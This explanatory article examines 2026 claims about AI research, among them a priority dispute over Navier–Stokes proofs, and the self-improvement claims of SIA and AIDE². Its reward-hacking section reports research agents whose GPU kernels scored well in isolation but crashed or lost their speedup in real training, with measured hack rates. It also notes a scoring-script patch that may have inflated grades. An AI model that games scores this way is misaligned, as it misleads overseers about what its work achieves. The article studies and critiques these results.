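| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI | Completes the Lean check and speaks with Buckmaster |
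| 7 September | Release their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its result about 12 hours later |

OpenAI and Buckmaster give conflicting accounts of the conversations on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that it would have been inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to co-author that rewrite. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". No independent body has examined either account.

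Splitting the claim into parts settles much of the dispute over who was first. Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the smooth-force Euler result, as OpenAI acknowledges in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and OpenAI was first with the smooth-force Navier–Stokes result. The strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called the heroes of the story.

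Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem as written, but that many experts picture the problem without any outside force. On that reading, OpenAI's September proof left the main question open.

The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI reached its proof independently. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and regarded OpenAI's use of a smooth force as "a bright red flag", because hardly anyone else was working that way. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It also said it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. The agents could plausibly have arrived at the same approach this way, without a leak. But OpenAI admitted that data from the pair's use of its products, with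 identifying details removed, might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. TNW lists what would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs.

People also disagree about how much the AI did alone. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. According to OpenAI's own account, staff moved agents between problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights from one group to another. None of that requires expertise in fluid dynamics, which Bubeck says the team lacked, but staff did more than give the AI the problem.

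Lean could verify both proofs within days, but it can't check rumours, training data or phone calls. The dispute may also make later claims harder to check. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in a post quoted by Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* that a rumour alone can now set off a huge AI effort on someone else's problem. If researchers respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, there will be fewer dated public documents to show who had an idea first.

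### How qualifiers narrow a claim

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) qualifies its claim to a "first unified demonstration" across data, model architectures and learning algorithms with "to our knowledge". An earlier system the team had not heard of would make a plain claim to be first false, but the qualified claim would still be true. Readers therefore need to know how thoroughly the team looked for earlier systems.

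The other qualifiers narrow the description itself, and removing them one at a time shows what each excludes. Without the requirement to cover all three areas, the claim fails because earlier work had already covered single areas. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had a neural network design the architecture of other networks in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and Esteban Real and colleagues evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). The word "unified" excludes anyone who might assemble the three parts from separate programs. In patent terms, the combination may be new, but an examiner would still have to ask whether it was obvious.

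A claim to be first is trivial when its qualifiers are so narrow that only one system fits them. ASI-Evolve's claim has more substance, since a single method that works on three different parts of AI development is of some interest. But the system's value depends far more on its results, which would be just as good if another system had been first. It produced 1,350 candidate architectures, of which 105 beat DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from a recent human improvement.

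Press coverage soon broadened the claim. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quoted the qualified sentence, but also said that the model "evolves" on its own and was nearly three times faster "at improving itself". The 0.97 points came from a separate model that ASI-Evolve had designed. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas, and called the system "an extremely efficient collaborative system".

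## Two claims from 2026 tested: SIA and AIDE²

Hexo Labs itself broadened the claim for SIA, whereas journalists had broadened the one for ASI-Evolve. Three versions of the SIA claim appeared at its launch in May 2026. In a press release, Hexo Labs called SIA the "world's first agent that teaches itself how to perform tasks and improve autonomously". In the announcement on its website, *Accelerating superintelligence starts with systems that build themselves*, the company called SIA the first self-improving AI system that can update both its own weights and its scaffold. In the technical paper, Hebbar and colleagues wrote only that, in a 15-row table, SIA was "to our knowledge, the only entry" that updates both in a single loop.

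The press release names AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a similar approach, but AlphaGo is a counterexample to the release's own claim because it had improved partly by playing against itself a decade earlier. Samuel's checkers program did the same in the 1950s. The release also names IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, an odd choice because Deep Blue's strength came mainly from fast search and an evaluation function that its engineers had tuned. If "agent" means a language model with a scaffold, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both came before SIA.

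The website's version is easier to test because it names two features to look for in older systems. The paper's version is the safest because it covers only the 15 rows that Hebbar and colleagues chose.

### How SIA works

SIA has three components that run on language models:

1. A Meta-Agent reads the description of a task and writes the first scaffold for a task agent.
2. The task agent, which runs on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, attempts the task. The system logs every prompt, tool call and answer.
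3. A Feedback-Agent reads the log and the scores. It then either rewrites the scaffold and leaves the weights alone, or trains the weights and leaves the scaffold alone. If it trains the weights, it also picks the training algorithm.
4. The task agent tries again, and the cycle continues until the allotted steps run out.

The Meta-Agent and the Feedback-Agent both run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The weight updates use LoRA adapters of rank 32. With F for the Feedback-Agent, each step has one of two results:

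F(θ, Σ) = (θ, Σ′) or F(θ, Σ) = (θ′, Σ).

F does not change, so SIA has the structure of ADAS, in which a fixed meta-agent improves a separate target, but with a second kind of edit. "Teaches itself" is a poor description of one company's frozen model editing and training another company's model. It fits only if "itself" means the whole loop, and even then the part that teaches learns nothing. The weight updates alone have a stronger claim to being self-improvement. Their training signal comes from gpt-oss-120b's own attempts, so they meet Ren and colleagues' definition in the same way as STaR and SEAL.

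Hebbar and colleagues don't present SIA as recursive. As future work, they propose training the component that chooses between the two kinds of update, which they write would create "a genuinely recursive structure". Hexo Labs also claims less on its home page than in the press release. There, it says that it "is building" a self-improving AI, and describes what people will be able to do once such a system is in place.

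The Feedback-Agent's freedom to choose is SIA's most distinctive feature, but the experiments hardly test it. On all three tasks, the agent began by editing the scaffold and switched to training when progress stalled, which a simple fixed rule could also have done. The agent used a different training algorithm on each task, but the paper includes no comparison with using the same algorithm throughout.

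### SIA's results on three tasks

Hebbar and colleagues tested SIA on Chinese criminal law, a program for a graphics chip, and the cleaning of noisy genetic data:

| Task | Measure | Prior best | First scaffold | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold and weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | Correct criminal charges | 45.0% | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| GPU kernel | Running time, lower is better | 1,161 µs | About 14,300 µs | 12,483 µs | 1,017 µs |
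| RNA denoising | Score, higher is better | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

In **LawBench**, the agent must match the facts of a case to one of 191 criminal charges. The scaffold edits raised the score by 36.5 points, mainly by building a conventional text classifier that weighs short sequences of characters. The weight updates then trained gpt-oss-120b to write better classification scripts. Hebbar and colleagues say the training also sharpened the model's grasp of closely related charges, such as different types of theft. But a model rewarded for accurate scripts may learn more about classifiers than about law. Asking the trained model to name the charges directly, without a script, would help distinguish the two kinds of learning.

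A more serious problem is that the model may have been trained on its test cases. LawBench has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases, and according to the paper, all the scores come from the held-out test cases. Yet the paper also describes each training attempt as a script "executed against the test split". If that is accurate, the training rewards came from the same 913 cases as the final score, so those cases were no longer held out. The scaffold edits had a similar weakness, because the Feedback-Agent worked from logs and scores on the evaluation dataset.

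Nobody can tell how much this inflated the 70.1 percent without testing on fresh cases. With 913 cases, chance typically moves such a score by about 1.5 points, so picking the highest-scoring of a hundred equally good scripts would add only about four points. Reinforcement learning can overfit more than that, since every round pushes the model towards whatever happens to work on those cases. Still, a gain of 20 points probably includes some real improvement. Hebbar and colleagues could have avoided the problem by taking the rewards from the 5,332 training cases.

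On the GPU kernel task, SIA beat TTT-Discover's result of 1,161 microseconds by 12.4 percent. SIA trained the same base model and reused TTT-Discover's training objective and much of its software. The paper doesn't include a run with weight updates alone, which would have shown how much SIA's scaffold edits added. The improvement is larger than the 42-microsecond difference between the two results that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported for their full method, but a single run of each system is weak evidence.

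The paper's more dramatic figure for this task is a 91.9 percent cut in running time compared with scaffold edits alone, but much of that cut reflects how little those edits achieved. The Daily Pac's *Hexo Labs Open-Sources SIA* (2026), a repost of a news article, reports that Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, made the kernel 1.50 times as fast as the starting version without SIA. SIA's scaffold edits made it only 1.14 times as fast.

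*SIA-W*, a conference abstract that appears to describe another version of the system on the same three tasks, reports that weight updates cut the kernel's running time by 19 percent, a much smaller cut than in the paper. If the final kernel was about as fast as in the paper, scaffold edits alone must have brought the time down to roughly 1,260 microseconds, compared with 12,483 in the paper. The abstract's other two gains, 16 points on LawBench and 19 percent on denoising, are close to the paper's 20.1 points and 20 percent.

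**RNA denoising.** Measurements of gene activity in single cells miss many active genes, and the task is to fill in the gaps. SIA's scaffold edits tuned the settings of an existing method, MAGIC, and matched the prior best. After the first round of weight training, the model added two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones, which makes sense because the data are counts. Hebbar and colleagues credit these lines with the rise to 0.289 and take this as evidence that weight updates supply knowledge that no scaffold can. Anyone could test this by pasting the two lines into the frozen system. If its score also rose to 0.289, the training would have helped to find a useful trick without giving the agent an ability that its scaffold could not hold.

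The size of the gain over earlier work is also unclear. The paper gives the prior best as 0.240, but the documentation published with the code, hexo-ai's *SIA (Self-Improving AI)*, gives it as 0.220. The improvement is 20 percent over the first figure and 31 percent over the second.

### The 350X figure and the released code

According to the press release, SIA accelerates "the path to superintelligence by 350X as indicated by a benchmark designed by OpenAI". The benchmark is apparently MLE-Bench, which the release mentions further down. MLE-Bench grades agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. A score can show that one agent is better than another at building models, but it doesn't measure how close either is to superintelligence. The release gives no calculation, baseline or unit for the 350, and the figure does not appear in the paper, as The Daily Pac notes. The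 company's other statements about MLE-Bench are more ordinary. The code's documentation ranks SIA first on the benchmark's hard tasks, and the website highlights one about predicting air pressure in a medical ventilator.

Hexo Labs deserves credit for releasing code under a licence that lets anyone use it, but the commands that hexo-ai documents cover only half of the claim. A user can choose a task, the models and the number of generations, and each generation produces a new agent program, a log and a note explaining the changes. None of the listed options is for training weights. The default model for the task agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights Anthropic does not release. The package's page, *SIA (Self-Improving Auto-researcher)*, likewise describes a loop that rewrites one Python file. Someone who followed these instructions would be running a scaffold editor, and many such systems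 existed before SIA.

### Prior art missing from SIA's table

The paper's table has two columns, one for editing the scaffold and one for editing the weights. Six of the 15 entries get a full "yes" for the scaffold, five get one for the weights, and only SIA gets both. The closest other entry is EUREKA (2023), with a "partial" for the scaffold and a "yes" for the weights. In EUREKA, a language model writes the scoring rules for training a separate control policy. Hebbar and colleagues distinguish it from SIA partly because the trained policy never updates the model that writes the rules. But SIA's trained model never updates the Feedback-Agent either.

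The table leaves out BetterTogether, which updated both prompts and weights in 2024. Hebbar and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the scaffold, so by their definition BetterTogether belongs in the table with two full marks. E-SPL, MetaClaw and the method of Ziems and colleagues, which all came out before SIA, belong there with two full marks as well. Work by Tiwari and colleagues, posted earlier in the same month as SIA's paper, is another candidate. The paper on AIDE², *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), cites it among methods that adapt a model's weights jointly with its prompts or other scaffold code.

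The website's claim is therefore false as worded, and the paper's "only entry" claim is true only because rows are missing from its table. The choice of columns also matters, because a third column for whether the improver itself changes would have shown "yes" for Hyperagents and "no" for SIA.

Hexo Labs could have made the narrower claim that SIA is the first system in which an AI agent decides whether to rewrite another agent's scaffold or train its weights. In all four of the earlier systems, people fixed the schedule of prompt and weight updates in advance, whereas SIA leaves the decision to an agent, which can also rewrite the scaffold's code. Even the narrower claim would need a proper search for earlier work and the words "to our knowledge". Other developers have since built on the combination of scaffold and weight updates. *ScienceBuddy* (Ling Yang, 2026) describes a research assistant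 that repeatedly improves its scaffold with the model fixed and then trains the model inside the improved scaffold.

### How AIDE² works

Weco AI announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026 as the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. In the company's fuller paper, published in September, Srikanth and colleagues still use the term but do not claim to be first.

AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program, such as code that trains a model to make predictions, and a way of scoring it. The agent edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, and it sees only a public score while it works. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data.

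The outer loop treats the research agent's own code as the program to be improved. It runs each version of the agent on a set of tasks and grades it by

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ rₜ,

where T is the number of tasks and rₜ is the private score of the solution that agent a handed in for task t. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. The rewrite becomes the new best version only if its grade is higher.

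The hidden score was useful because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the current version on the public score. A loop that relied on the public score might have adopted them.

The starting agent was a pared-down version of Weco's older agent, AIDE, without its special machinery for machine-learning tasks. Weco's staff had developed the human-tuned agent for production over two years. It served as the baseline for the comparisons and also as the outer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and produced the rewrites. All versions in the inner loop ran on a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, and neither model's weights changed.

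### The eight-day run

In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the human-tuned agent's 0.749. Of two more runs of the same kind, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that AIDE² improved, because luck alone could produce a similar number. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop testing 99 worthless proposals would accept about four of them by luck, and seven or more in roughly one run in ten. The three runs of AIDE² averaged a little over four. Luck is a less likely explanation for the rise in the grade, because the typical random error would have to be about 0.03 to produce it, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. Testing on tasks from outside the run is still the only way to settle whether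 AIDE² improved.

One of the changes may also have raised the score without improving the agent's research. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and version 85, the last one accepted, contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken test when it could have exploited it. The repair was sensible, but the same answers may score higher after it.

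### Results on outside benchmarks

Weco's July report used three outside benchmarks, according to Noqta. The September paper adds a fourth, FML-Bench, which consists of research problems in machine learning. ALE-Bench contains long optimisation problems from programming contests, and WeatherBench 2 asks the agent to improve a physics-based weather forecasting program. None of these tasks influenced the run. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, with one standard error:

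| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both evolved versions clearly beat the starting agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench, FML-Bench and WeatherBench 2, though WeatherBench 2 is a single task with three runs per agent. This is good evidence that AIDE² produced a better research agent, not just one that suited its own tests.

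The results against the human-tuned agent are less consistent. On FML-Bench the agents tied. On MLE-Bench, version 85 led by about one standard error, which chance could easily produce, while version 47 had a clearer lead. Noqta quotes gains of 0.053 and 0.042 on MLE-Bench with very low p-values, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. Those gains match the improvement over the starting agent, which was much larger than the improvement over the human-tuned one.

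The biggest win was on ALE-Bench, where the human-tuned agent did no better than the stripped-down starting agent. Two years of engineering had evidently not improved its performance on contest problems, so beating it there shows less than the phrase "two years of expert tuning" suggests. On WeatherBench 2, the evolved versions' advantage was mainly reliability. They found the same kind of improvement in every run, while the human-tuned agent found something comparable in at most one run out of three.

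The gains came from familiar kinds of engineering changes. The starting agent always works on its best solution so far. Version 85 develops five styles of solution, such as "conservative" and "ensemble", and divides its effort among them according to how well each is doing. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history. By the end of a run, this made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left money for more attempts.

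The new scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the evolved scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original. Part of this advantage arose because 48 of the starting agent's runs in this experiment ended early, when its growing prompt no longer fit in the model's context window. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5 they were within the margin of error.

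### Reward hacking

An agent reward hacks when it raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this with GPU kernels, a kind of task AIDE² had not seen. Each agent first made a kernel run faster in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a real model, and counted it as a hack if it crashed or kept less than half of its speedup.

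The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 39 percent for version 47 and 32 percent for version 85. The human-tuned agent's rate was 39 percent. The July figures were slightly higher, at 63 percent for the starting agent, 34 percent for version 85 and 42 percent for the human-tuned agent.

All these percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. In the September figures, the starting agent hacked on 21 of them, version 85 on 12 and the human-tuned agent on 15. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the three-case difference between version 85 and the human-tuned agent means very little.

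The cause of the fall is also unclear. Noqta describes a three-layer defence that the system had built for itself: prompt instructions, checks on the output and a rule against suspiciously high scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

### Did the better agent become a better improver?

In the main run, the human-tuned agent wrote all 99 rewrites and the improved versions wrote none. ADAS also leaves all the rewriting to a fixed meta-agent. The abstract's claim that AIDE² "proposes changes to its own code" is true if "its own" covers a family of agents with the same basic design. The eight-day run was not recursive by the stricter test, which requires the improved version to carry out later rounds.

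Weco tested the recursive version separately, in a swap test it calls the ignition test. Version 47 and the human-tuned agent each served as the outer agent for three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-tuned agent. Runs with version 47 got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive because three runs each are too few.

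The result doesn't prove that version 47 was no better at improving agents. The main run also finished near 0.78, so the tasks may have left little room for a better improver to stand out. The test also didn't try the starting agent, from which version 47 descends, as the improver. If the starting agent had done much worse than version 47, Weco would have had evidence that the run had improved its agents' ability to improve others, even though version 47 didn't overtake the human-tuned agent.

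### What remains of "first evidence"

Weco has its own scale for recursive self-improvement. At Level 1, an autonomous system improves itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand. Level 2, or ignition, requires the newer version to be a better improver than its predecessor with the same budget, according to wording quoted by the website iCompaas. Weco claimed only Level 1 and, Noqta reports, did not think the current system was near an intelligence explosion.

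However, the announcement's title uses the broader term, and AIDE² was not first under either meaning of "recursive". Srikanth and colleagues call a loop recursive if each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both met that condition in 2025, and their papers reported gains. If "recursive" instead means that the improver gets better, the studies of STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents had all reported evidence of that before July 2026. Each of these results has weaknesses, but all are stronger evidence of a better improver than a test whose final scores were 0.780 and 0.782.

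According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI had also written of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems before Weco's announcement. Because this was a remark rather than an experiment, it doesn't weaken Weco's claim to evidence.

The claim is stronger if limited to Level 1. Weco asked for a fair human baseline, several successive improvements, success on more than one benchmark and fixed budgets. AIDE² beat its developers' own production agent on some outside benchmarks at equal cost, which none of the earlier systems discussed here did.

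It remains doubtful that the system met one part of Level 1, improving itself "more efficiently" than people could. Eight days is much less than two years, but the agent that wrote the rewrites was the product of those two years. The run shows what the engineers' best agent could do with a simpler, related agent, but it can't show that the loop would have reached the same result without the engineers' work.

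### The same tests for both systems

| Test | SIA | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Doubtful on LawBench; no separate test data on the other two tasks | Yes, four outside benchmarks |
| Equal budgets | Not reported | Yes, between the agents compared |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Three runs of the loop; outside tests for one |
| Ablations | Scaffold edits alone; no weight updates alone | None of the separate changes |
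| Better improver | Not tested; the improver is fixed | Tested, inconclusive |
| Outside replication | None reported | None reported |

SIA's scaffold-only version stopped when progress stalled, while the full version went on to use additional training on H100 chips. Part of the difference between their results could therefore come from the extra computation and not from training in particular. Giving the scaffold-only version the same amount of extra computation for further attempts would have tested this. The AIDE² comparison is stronger on this point because each agent had $5 per run on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, $15 on WeatherBench 2 and 100 steps on FML-Bench. Its paper does not compare the cost of the eight-day search with what Weco spent on two years of engineering.

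The shortage of repeated runs affects both systems, though not equally. The SIA paper gives no error bars and does not report how many times Hebbar and colleagues ran the loop, so the large gap between its kernel result and that of *SIA-W* is unexplained. For AIDE², the error bars in the benchmark table show how much two finished agents vary between attempts, but not how good the agents from a fresh eight-day run would be. The two extra runs suggest that the loop usually finds something, but the paper reports no outside benchmark scores for the agents they produced.

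Neither set of ablations isolates the feature that gives the system its name. SIA still needs a run with weight updates alone and another in which a fixed rule replaces the Feedback-Agent's choices. For AIDE², a useful control would be to rewrite the starting agent 99 separate times and keep the best version. If that version did as well as the one produced by seven successive improvements, the loop would be mostly a broad search, with little gain from building on earlier improvements. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the evolved agents matter and which are leftovers from earlier steps.

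Hebbar and colleagues themselves raise another concern about SIA. Because both kinds of update optimize the same score, the scaffold and the weights may come to depend on each other's quirks. The pair could then score well but fail as soon as someone changes either one.

SIA's results show, at most, that on three tasks a Claude-based agent reached better scores when it could both rewrite a scaffold and train a model than when it could only rewrite the scaffold. The size of the improvement is uncertain, especially on LawBench. AIDE²'s results support the stronger claim that an automated loop, run by an agent that people had built, turned a simple research agent into one that matched or beat its builders' own agent on four outside benchmarks at the same cost per run.
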